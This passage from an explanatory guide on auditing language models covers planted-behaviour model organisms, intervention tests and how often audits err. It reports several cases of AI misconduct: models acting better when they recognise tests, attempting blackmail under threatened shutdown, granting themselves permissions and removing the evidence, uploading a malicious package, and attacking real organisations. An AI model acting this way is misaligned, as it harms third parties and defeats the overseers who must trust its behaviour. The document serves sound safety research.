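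Their organisms each have one of three harmless behaviours: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes when the conversation turns to food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. The researchers planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six used transcripts, documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, which they call integrated training, they repeated the DPO stage from OLMo2-1B's original training but changed or added less than 2.5% of the examples. This is meant to approximate a model whose ordinary training data happened to favour the behaviour.

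They did all this with both OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which gives 42 organisms. The other 19 of the 61 repeat some of these with the training data in a different order or from a different source.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training so that the seven versions would show the behaviour about equally often. They then gave each organism 435 test prompts and measured the share of answers that showed the behaviour. In the OLMo organisms, the false facts appeared in 23–31% of answers, the Italian preference in 9–15%, and the submarines in 75–81%. On prompts about other subjects, no organism in the main results showed the behaviour in more than 1% of answers.

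They also had a language model read ordinary answers from each organism and guess the behaviour. It did moderately well with the submarine organisms trained on documents, so they left those organisms out of the main comparison. A white-box success on an organism proves little if anyone can find the behaviour by reading its ordinary answers.

### How much the recipe still mattered

With the rates matched, the scores still varied widely. The table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo organisms. The researchers applied the lens to the difference between each organism's last-layer activations and the original model's. Each figure is the average share of probability on words related to the behaviour.

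| Training method | False cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0% | under 0.1% | 3.4% |
| DPO with unrelated data | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| DPO alone | 0% | under 0.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts alone | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents with unrelated data | 2.1% | under 0.1% | left out |
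| Documents alone | 2.4% | under 0.1% | left out |

Among the submarine organisms, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest. The strength of the behaviour can't explain the gap, because the lowest-scoring organism mentioned submarines slightly more often in its answers than the highest-scoring one did (80.5% against 75.2%). The training recipe that produced the most readable organisms also varied with the behaviour. It was documents for the cake organisms, DPO with unrelated data for the Italian one, and plain transcripts for the submarine one. Many of the small scores are within the noise, which the researchers estimated by scoring each organism for behaviours it didn't have.

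The ranking of the recipes sometimes changed with the base model as well. For activation oracles and steering, the two base models gave similar rankings on Italian food but substantially different ones on cakes. Submarine organisms trained on newly generated examples were generally harder to read than those trained on adapted existing ones, even with the same behaviour and training method. Shuffling the data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake organisms, most of which were hard to read in any order.

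Integrated training produced the lowest or close to the lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in every family and on both base models. The logit lens did not follow this pattern on Italian food.

Adding unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues recommend, had no consistent effect once the rates were matched. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it clearly lowered the score in two, clearly raised it in two, and left it about the same in four. The two studies differ in several ways, so matching may not fully explain why their results differ. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a particular need, because in all six of their comparisons it made the organism's written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's. A tester therefore can't assume that mixing in other data makes the test harder or more realistic.

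### Organisms that learn from other organisms

Szablewski and colleagues also used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. They trained 96 students and excluded one because its answers were incoherent. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, to prevent the teacher from passing on hidden signals that only a closely related model would pick up. The researchers then matched each student to its teacher, or to a comparable organism, on how often it showed the behaviour.

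Their activation-oracle score is the share of judgements in which a language model correctly identified the behaviour from the oracle's descriptions alone. It averaged 41.1% for the trained organisms and 16.3% for their students. The students' average was lower for every behaviour and on both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. Students of DPO-trained teachers scored lowest, at 5.6%, while students of transcript-trained teachers scored 28.9%.

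The researchers suggest that the first generation is easy to read partly because its training data has an unnatural style. The student is trained on the behaviour only as it appears in its teacher's normal writing, so it may not acquire the same signature. If that is right, a method that passes on the teacher and fails on the student was probably relying on the signature. But the students differ from their teachers in base model as well as in training, and the researchers ran only the activation oracle on most students.

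Distillation can also make a behaviour easier to discover. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes students that learned from 14 of the AuditBench models. An auditor that read the models' answers, with no list of possible behaviours, needed fewer answers to identify the behaviour in a student than in the original organism. It recognised the topic more reliably than the exact trigger. These students were much larger, and the auditor questioned them instead of reading their activations. A distilled organism may therefore be hard for an activation oracle but easy for an auditor that asks questions, so testers should measure an organism's difficulty separately for each method.

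### With and without the original model

The logit-lens scores in the table depend on subtracting the original model's activations. Without that step, the score for the most readable submarine organism drops from 68.7% to about 0.001%. A model's activations on unrelated text mostly reflect that text, and the subtraction removes most of what the two models have in common.

Access to the original model also changes which organisms look hard. Activation oracles' scores varied widely across the Italian-food organisms when they had this access, but were roughly constant without it. AuditBench's white-box tools worked on the target model alone, which may be one reason the logit lens and SAEs helped so little there.

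An auditor inside a company may have a version of the target saved before some stage of training, but an outside auditor may have only the finished model. The comparison version doesn't have to be an exact predecessor. Minder and colleagues repeated their test on false-fact organisms from two model families, using a version from before chat training as the reference, and their agent did about as well. This worked because narrow training had left a trace strong enough to stand out from the other changes. If the target acquired its behaviour gradually, the difference between versions may contain no trace that strong. If the saved version already had the behaviour, subtracting its activations could remove the evidence.

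A tester should therefore give the method the same access on the testbed as it will have in the audit. If the method needed the original model to pass, an auditor can learn very little from that result when the target's original model is unavailable.

### Reporting the range and the worst case

A single average over many organisms mostly reflects which recipes the tester happened to include. Had AuditBench contained only document-trained models, batched text completion would have scored about 85%. A more useful report gives the results by recipe, next to what the same investigator achieves without the tool:

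| What to report | Batched text completion in AuditBench |
|---|---|
| Average over all four groups | 58.0%, compared with 35.5% for no extra tool |
| Highest reported group score | 86.6% (documents, supervised), a gain of 46 points |
| Smallest gain | At most 2.1 points (transcripts, KTO) |
| Access required | Ability to continue plain text outside the chat format |
| Investigator | Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten guesses |

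For a white-box method, the report should also give the score on matched controls and say whether the method had access to the original model. For an organism without a known matching rate, it should say how often the behaviour appeared, since failing on a weak behaviour means something different from failing on a strong one.

The lowest score will usually look worse than it really is, because it is the worst of several noisy results. If a method has a 50% chance of success on every organism, and there are eight recipes with 14 organisms each, chance alone will bring the lowest of the eight scores down to about 31% on average. Running the method 16 times on each organism reduces the noise from the investigator, but not the noise from the tester's choice of behaviours. To check a low score, the tester can build new organisms with the worst recipe and test again. If the score recovers, the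 first result was probably bad luck, and if it stays low, the tester has found a real weakness.

The tester should also hold out at least one recipe while the method is being developed. The developers can use the other recipes to choose layers, thresholds and steering strengths, then fix those settings before trying the method on any held-out recipe. Repeating this with a different recipe held out each time shows how well the method works on a kind of organism it wasn't tuned for, which is closer to the auditor's situation.

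How much the worst case matters depends on how the tool will be used. Suppose the deception probe ranks transcripts well on organisms from four recipes but no better than chance on those from a fifth. It may still be worth using to sort transcripts for review. For a decision to release a model, the fifth result should count as a failure unless the auditor has good reason to think the target is unlike the organisms from that recipe. A tool that makes the investigator perform worse on some recipes, as honesty steering did, is a poor choice for either purpose.

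### What a change of recipe cannot cover

In all of these recipes, a developer first decides what the model should do wrong. A method's worst score covers only the organisms people have built, and the target model may be harder to audit than any of them. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their groups best represents the difficulty of auditing future models. Integrated training is meant to come closer, but it changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier to be harder to detect, but they have not tested this.

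More recipes of the same kind would not remove their study's other limits. Models with 1 billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a fondness for submarines gives a model no reason to hide anything. Even with more varied recipes, the ranking of methods might not hold at a larger scale. AuditBench uses a much larger model and more worrying behaviours, but it does not match the strength of those behaviours, so neither study fully compensates for the other's limits.

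Varying the training recipe doesn't correct wrong ground-truth labels either. If none of the organisms trained to lie about a belief holds that belief, the results will be about something other than lying, even if they are consistent across five recipes. Matching the rates also doesn't rule out damage from training, and Wang and colleagues warn that optimising for their health checks could produce organisms that score well without being realistic.

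Rare behaviours are also harder to measure. The matched organisms show their behaviour in roughly 10% to 80% of the answers where it is supposed to appear, so a few hundred prompts are enough to measure the rate. If a model misbehaved once in a million relevant conversations, a tester would need about ten million conversations to see ten cases, and far more to match several organisms' rates to within a few per cent of each other. Nobody currently knows whether a method's range on common behaviours can be used to predict its range on behaviours that rare.

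## Confirming findings on the audited model by intervention

Testing on more organisms never fully settles whether a method's performance transfers to the target model, because none of them is the target. For some findings, an auditor with access to the target's weights can avoid this problem by testing the finding on the target itself. If a method reports that the target uses a certain concept, the auditor can predict what a specific change to that concept's activations would do, make the change, and check whether the prediction was right.

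### Writing the prediction first

Almost any strong intervention changes something, and people can usually explain the change afterwards. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the danger, using a model that, like the one in the blue-team game, was trained to exploit biases in reward models. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The analysis showed that features for reward-model biases contributed to this answer, but other pathways contributed more. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

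This result fits the analysis because the features did contribute, but an unchanged answer of "Chocolate" would also have fitted because stronger pathways remained. The intervention shows that the features influence the answer, but it would test the rest of the analysis only if someone had written down the expected size of the effect beforehand.

An auditor can make the test more severe by following these steps:

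1. **Write the prediction.** State which activations to change, at which layers and tokens, and what the model should then do.
2. **List the effects to exclude.** Name abilities and internal features that the change should leave alone. If everything changes, the intervention has probably disrupted the model in general.
3. **Add random controls.** Make changes of equal size along random directions, or along randomly chosen features, at the same layers and tokens.
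4. **Grade the dose.** Try several strengths, from barely noticeable upwards, and report them all. An effect that appears only at the highest strength may come from damage.
5. **Use fresh inputs.** Test on prompts that played no part in producing the finding, and count the failures.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues produced their findings with attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to its next word. They trained a replacement for the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. The replacement was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added terms to correct the replacement's errors. The graph shows which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others and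 the output. They then removed minor connections and grouped features with related meanings.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes, but it described the replacement model, so it was only a hypothesis about the original model.

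To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model:

| Features suppressed | Features that weakened | Features that stayed about the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" | "say a capital" |
| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" | "Texas" |

With "Dallas" suppressed, the model named other state capitals. With "say a capital" suppressed, it gave words that were not capitals.

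They then replaced the intermediate step, first running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect the capital of California, and a merely disrupted model would be unlikely to produce it.

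Lindsey and colleagues chose the feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, though they did not formally register their hypotheses. Their technique holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer match the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

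A finding can also rule out effects at particular locations. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing them and adding a different word's feature changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at that line break, not at other tokens. That would be surprising if the intervention simply made the new word more likely everywhere.

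The researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of the computation.

### Whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes testing the model on 100 honeypots, scenarios that offer an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising the test, and researchers used interventions to investigate this possibility.

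The researchers selected 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". They computed each of the other four by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt, such as a statement that a scenario is real, from its activations on another, such as a statement that the scenario is fictional. They then steered the model away from each direction at every token.

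| Test | Mentioned a test (unmodified) | Misaligned actions (unmodified) | Misaligned actions (steered) | Claude Sonnet 4, an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% for the most effective directions; 0–5% for most | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not stated |

Steering along each of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often in the honeypots. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features of the same size as the chosen ones. These reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. Random features are a better control than arbitrary directions because a model may hardly respond to arbitrary directions.

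The largest effect is too big to be explained by picking the best of 14 directions. If every disturbance to the model caused misbehaviour in 1% of scenarios, each direction would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing eight or more cases in 100. A direction that produced a single case is much weaker evidence, since the chance of at least one case would be 63%.

The control is incomplete because the researchers matched the random features in size to the SAE features but not to the four directions from paired prompts. They also adjusted the steering strengths informally to get the largest visible effects without garbling the text. This makes the percentages hard to interpret as estimates of how often the model would misbehave if it believed a scenario was real.

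The results also don't show that the steered model reasoned normally under a different belief. In one example, it deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, whereas unsteered models usually discuss such decisions when they misbehave. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made it take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning. Some directions may also have combined recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, so that steering removed both. The researchers think this less likely because neither the paired prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct.

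They also looked for the effect without intervening. They sampled 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four of the SAE features was slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were misaligned. This suggests that the features play a small part in ordinary behaviour.

The researchers conclude that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. This conclusion is reasonable for the honeypots, but the financial-crimes result shows why an auditor shouldn't extend it to every scenario.

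### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, later reached a similar result with the Jacobian lens. This refines the logit lens by first translating middle-layer activations into the form used at the last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(l) h))

Here h is the activation at layer *l*, W is the final matrix, and norm is the usual rescaling. J(l) measures how a small change at layer *l* affects the last layer at the same and later tokens, averaged over 1,000 prompts. If J(l) left h unchanged, the formula would give the logit lens. The output ranks words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

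When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Because these rates include the failures, they are better evidence of how often the technique works than a single striking example is.

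The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer without changing the model's reasoning. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as one would expect if the model used it to compute the answer.

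They also tested behavior that a swap should not change. When the model read a Spanish passage and was asked to name an author who wrote in that language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But with the same swap, the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed answers about the language on essentially every trial and had almost no effect on continuations.

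The safety test used a scenario in which the model can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. After directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" were removed from the middle layers, the share of responses that identified the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

This supports the system card's conclusion using a different way of choosing directions, though on the same model and from the same company. The confirmation is less convincing because the researchers chose the words to remove from those the lens showed on the same six test prompts, and because they compared the altered runs only with unmodified ones. An auditor who wants to rely on the result should repeat the test on new scenarios and also try removing an equal number of unrelated words. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an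 outside commentator agrees that the lens has found something significant but warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact.

### System cards and incident assessments in 2026

Some white-box findings of 2026 come from reading activations. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article, reports that representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active when Claude Mythos Preview gave itself a permission it should not have had and then removed the evidence. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use.

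A reading like this can help an auditor decide where to look, but it is mainly evidence that something can be read from the model. To show that "concealment" helped cause a cover-up, an auditor would have to suppress that concept in the model and check whether the cover-up became less frequent, using the same controls as before.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between readings and interventions. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security exercise. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, although it was connected to the real internet. The investigators wanted to know whether its activations showed doubts it had not expressed.

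The investigators used natural language autoencoders, which write descriptions of activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that something was real. A second tool found representations of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of the relevant tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive, because the autoencoders can invent things and the second tool produces only scores for single words. The investigators trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than either tool.

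The investigators edited the transcript instead of the activations. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, they inserted evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time, as before. If they had measured only what the model said, they might have concluded that such evidence would stop the upload.

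In another incident, an internal research model stopped attacking a real company in 5.5% of reruns. When the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, it stopped every time. They also tried a neutral statement as a control, like a random direction in a steering experiment. The model then stopped in 14% of reruns, so inserting any text may have had a small effect.

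The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This is another reason to predict and measure a model's actions, as well as what it says or represents about them.

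### An effect the network never produces

An intervention can also produce exactly the predicted output by a route that the unmodified model doesn't use. Activation patching carries this risk when researchers replace only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. Take a network with one input, x, and three hidden units:

- Unit 1 = x
- Unit 2 = x
- Unit 3 = 0 for every input
- Output = 1 × Unit 1 + 0 × Unit 2 + 2 × Unit 3

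The output is always x, and it comes entirely from Unit 1. Unit 2 is disconnected from the output, while Unit 3 is connected but dormant.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activations from x = 5, but only along the direction that points equally towards Units 2 and 3. The two runs differ by 4 in Unit 2 and by 0 in Unit 3. The part of this difference along the chosen direction is 2 in each unit, so the patch raises Unit 2 from 1 to 3 and Unit 3 from 0 to 2. The output is then 1 + 0 + 4 = 5.

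This is what the researcher would expect if Units 2 and 3 carried the input to the output, but they don't. Replacing both units completely shows this, because they become 5 and 0 and the output stays at 1.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) found this illusion in a real language model. On the indirect-object task, patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. The part of the direction that best distinguished the two kinds of sentence was disconnected from the output, so the effect came from the other part. The illusion persisted when they used 100 dimensions instead of one.

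Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). The paper also notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues considered valid had a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place, too. A gap between the two effects is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the finding is false. One innocent explanation is that other parts of the state push the output the opposite way and partly cancel the direction's effect when a researcher patches the whole state.

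The dispute matters less if the auditor only claims that a direction can control the model. If the claim is that the unmodified model uses the direction, the auditor has to show that the pathway the intervention acts through is also active in ordinary runs. Keeping the intervention within the normal size of activation differences isn't enough to show this. In the three-unit network, the patch has a length of about 2.8, less than the natural difference of 4, yet it gives Unit 3 a value that never occurs naturally. *Whose Effect Is It?* makes the same point about learned interventions, which can activate a hidden pathway without exceeding the normal scale of the activations.

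The swaps that Gurnee and colleagues made also change only a small part of the activations, so the illusion could affect them, but one result is evidence against this. They applied swaps such as France for China across 16 kinds of question, and 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the unmodified run. If the swaps had worked through a dormant route, we would have less reason to expect success to depend on how active the concept already was. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number of successes to 101.

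Steering can also mislead by pushing the model into an abnormal state. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have. An auditor can check for this by giving the model ordinary tasks at the same steering strength and by comparing its activations with their usual range. If the model can no longer do unrelated arithmetic, its confession to deception under that steering is weak evidence.

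### Findings and clean results

When a finding passes these checks, the auditor can rely on it without knowing how often the method is right in general. Attribution graphs gave useful insight on only about a quarter of prompts, but their failures on other prompts don't weaken the Sacramento result. Even a method that did badly on every testbed could suggest a hypothesis that the auditor then confirms on the audited model. Passing a testbed is therefore not necessary for trusting a positive finding of this kind.

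An intervention confirms only the claim that the auditor tested. It can show that a direction affects certain behaviour on certain inputs, but not that the label is exactly right or that no other neurons could have the same effect. Testbeds are still useful for checking the intervention technique. Someone who had tried direction patching on the three-unit network would know to look for dormant routes.

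If a method reports no hidden objective, the auditor can't confirm that result by intervention, because there is no direction to suppress and no effect to predict. The model may have no such objective, or the method may have missed it.

Gurnee and colleagues show how a method can miss information a model uses. They had a model continue passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. It broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But the Jacobian lens showed no numbers, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not move the line breaks. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked a question that required the count. They warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might likewise bypass the representations the lens can read.

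In a case more relevant to auditing, Gurnee and colleagues applied both lenses to the model from the blue-team game, which had a known hidden objective. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" or "bias" even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither. An auditor using only the logit lens would have found no sign of the objective.

A clean result may be only weak evidence that a model has no dangerous objective, even when interventions confirm every true finding. Suppose 10 of 100 models have such an objective, and a method finds it in 3 of them. Interventions confirm all three findings and eliminate every false alarm. Of the 97 models with no confirmed finding, 7 still have the objective, so a clean result lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7%. Better confirmation of the three findings wouldn't change that probability, which depends on how many cases the method misses.

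Lindsey and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own method, writing that in a safety case, failing to find a problem would provide only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous. A white-box method can't reveal activations that occur only in a situation nobody has tried. This concern proved practical in the Mythos 5 incident, where Anthropic's pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe, partly because nobody had tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

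Developers still have to use clean results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment, and it also lists other arguments, including experience with earlier models. The argument from the assessment is more plausible for a pervasive problem, which would have many chances to appear, than for one that depends on a rare context. Its strength depends on how likely the assessment was to find such a problem if it existed.

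One objection to the asymmetry is that interventions can also provide evidence of absence. When Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition in the financial-crimes scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still never misbehaved. This is evidence against the idea that the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. However, the model may also have represented the test in ways the 14 directions didn't capture, and the result covers only those scenarios.

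In principle, an auditor could go further and account for everything the model computes. If the known components reproduced all of the model's behaviour and the auditor understood each one, no objective could remain hidden. Current methods are far from this. Attribution graphs contain error terms that nobody can interpret, take attention patterns as given, and each cover only a single prompt.

High and low scores from the deception probe therefore need different support. If the probe flags a report about the model's work, the auditor can check the report against the logs, then suppress the probe's direction in similar new tasks and see whether false reports become less common. If the probe flags nothing, the auditor cannot use interventions on the audited model to estimate how often the probe would have missed a model that was deceiving its developers. That estimate requires models known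 to deceive, so the auditor needs testbeds again.

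## Measuring how often the audit is wrong

Medical researchers estimate how often a test misses a disease by trying it on people whose condition they have established another way. Auditors can do the same by running the full audit on some models that have a known problem and others that are clean, then counting the mistakes.

### Counting models

Every audited model belongs in one of four cells:

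| | Model has the problem | Model is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Audit flags the model | a (correct flags) | b (false alarms) |
| Audit clears the model | c (misses) | d (correct clearances) |

The counts give four rates:

- Sensitivity = a ÷ (a + c), the share of affected models that the audit flags
- Specificity = d ÷ (b + d), the share of clean models that it clears
- Positive predictive value = a ÷ (a + b), the share of flagged models that have the problem
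- Negative predictive value = d ÷ (c + d), the share of cleared models that are clean

Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, credits Yerushalmy with introducing the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947. The method in the earlier example found 3 of 10 hidden objectives and raised no false alarms after confirmation, so its sensitivity was 30% and its specificity was 100%.

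We should count the audit's errors by model because the decision to release is about a model. Researchers usually test probes on single replies, but a probe that scores well on replies can still give useless verdicts on models. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest replies and an auditor collects 10,000 replies from each model. A completely honest model will get about 100 flags, so if one flag is enough to fail a model, practically every honest model will fail. The auditor needs a rule that turns thousands of scores into one verdict, such as failing a model when the probe flags more than 3% of its replies, and has to test that rule on whole models.

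Published detection and false-alarm rates sometimes use different units. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents at work, replayed through a second model to obtain activations. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns (single steps in a run), a probe for falsification caught 56.8% of the runs that contained it. The 56.8% and the 98% of neutral turns left unflagged should not be paired as sensitivity and specificity, because one is a share of runs and the other a share of turns. If one flagged turn were enough to flag a run, and turns were independent, about a third of honest runs with 20 turns would be falsely flagged (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33).

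### What a flag means when problems are rare

Sensitivity and specificity don't tell an auditor how likely it is that a flagged model has the problem. That also depends on the base rate, the share of models that have it. If *p* is the base rate,

chance of a problem after a flag = sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

chance of a problem after a clean result = (1 − sensitivity) × p ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × p + specificity × (1 − p)]

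Take an audit with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 10,000 models:

| | 1% of models have the problem | 30% of models have the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Affected and flagged | 80 | 2,400 |
| Clean but flagged | 990 | 700 |
| Affected but cleared | 20 | 600 |
| Clean and cleared | 8,910 | 6,300 |
| Chance of a problem after a flag | 7.5% | 77% |
| Chance of a problem after a clean result | 0.2% | 8.7% |

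Most of the audit's flags are false alarms at the lower base rate and correct at the higher one. In the left-hand column, the risk after a clean result is very low mainly because 99% of those models were clean before the audit. Whatever the base rate, a flag multiplies the odds of a problem by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22.

Nobody knows the base rate of hidden objectives in newly trained models, and we can't estimate it from a testbed. The teaching chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* makes the same point about medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately. Because the researchers choose the proportions, such a study can't show how likely disease is before or after the test. Likewise, a tester who builds two bad models and three good ones has chosen the 40% rate of bad models.

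For a single new model, the base rate is a judgement based on how its developers trained it and what earlier models did. An auditor can avoid defending a single number by working backwards from the risk they would accept. With the audit above, a clean result brings the chance of a problem below 1% only if it was already below about 4.3%. An initial estimate of 10% would fall only to about 2.4%.

### How many models a test needs

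The 80% and 90% in this example were invented. To estimate real ones, an auditor needs enough models, and most tests have very few. Suppose an audit catches all five of the affected models in a test. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent models is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

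(1 − m)⁵ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

A perfect score on five models is therefore compatible with an audit that misses 45% of the time. With 10 models, the upper limit on the miss rate is 26%, with 30 it is 10%, and with 59 it is 5%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 affected models with no misses, or about 470 with one miss. To measure specificity, the auditor needs a separate sample of clean models, and the arithmetic is the same.

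These numbers assume that cases are independent, which is hard to achieve when models share a base model, a recipe or a planted behaviour. If a method found the behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, and we counted them as independent, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 5%. But the models cover only 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. If a method that finds a behaviour in one version nearly always finds it in the other three, the limit is closer to 19%.

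Auditing the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent try to tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless. The agent could read the training data and question the model before and after training, and it gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited eight harmful models and five benign ones, 20 times each. With all its tools, it detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

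That rate amounts to one false alarm in 100 audits of five benign models. Allowing no false alarms would have cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%, so a single audit accounts for a difference of 50 percentage points. The 56.2% was also the best result among nine combinations of tools at that false-positive rate. The audits show how much the agent's verdict varies when it audits the same model again, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would judge a new benign model.

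Statisticians have a rough formula for the number of independent cases that repeated measurements are worth:

effective number = total ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here *k* is the number of audits per model and *r* is the correlation between audits of the same model. If *r* were 0.5 (an invented figure), the 100 benign audits would provide only as much information as 100 ÷ 10.5, or between nine and ten, independent audits. Even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 27%.

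### Clear cases and healthy controls

Adding more cases doesn't help if they are unlike the cases the test will be used on. In medicine, the easiest way to make a test look good is to compare severely ill people with healthy ones. Severe illness is easier to detect, which raises sensitivity, and healthy volunteers seldom have other conditions that resemble the disease, which raises specificity. In practice, doctors use tests on people whose symptoms could have several causes.

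*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* measures this effect with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among affected people divided by the odds of a flag among unaffected people. The invented audit above has a ratio of (0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 36. Medical studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls reported ratios 4.9 times as high as studies without that fault. If the audit's ratio were inflated by the same factor and its 90% specificity were correct, its true sensitivity would be about 45% instead of 80%.

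The 95% confidence interval for the 4.9 runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Two smaller effects are better established. Reported ratios were 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2) in studies that looked back at existing records, and 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1) in studies that did not enrol patients consecutively.

Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out in 1978 that a test's accuracy depends on the mix of cases, so a study needs a broad range of both diseased and non-diseased patients. They thought attention to this might have prevented the early optimism, and later disappointment, over two tests, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein doctors had hoped would reveal cancer.

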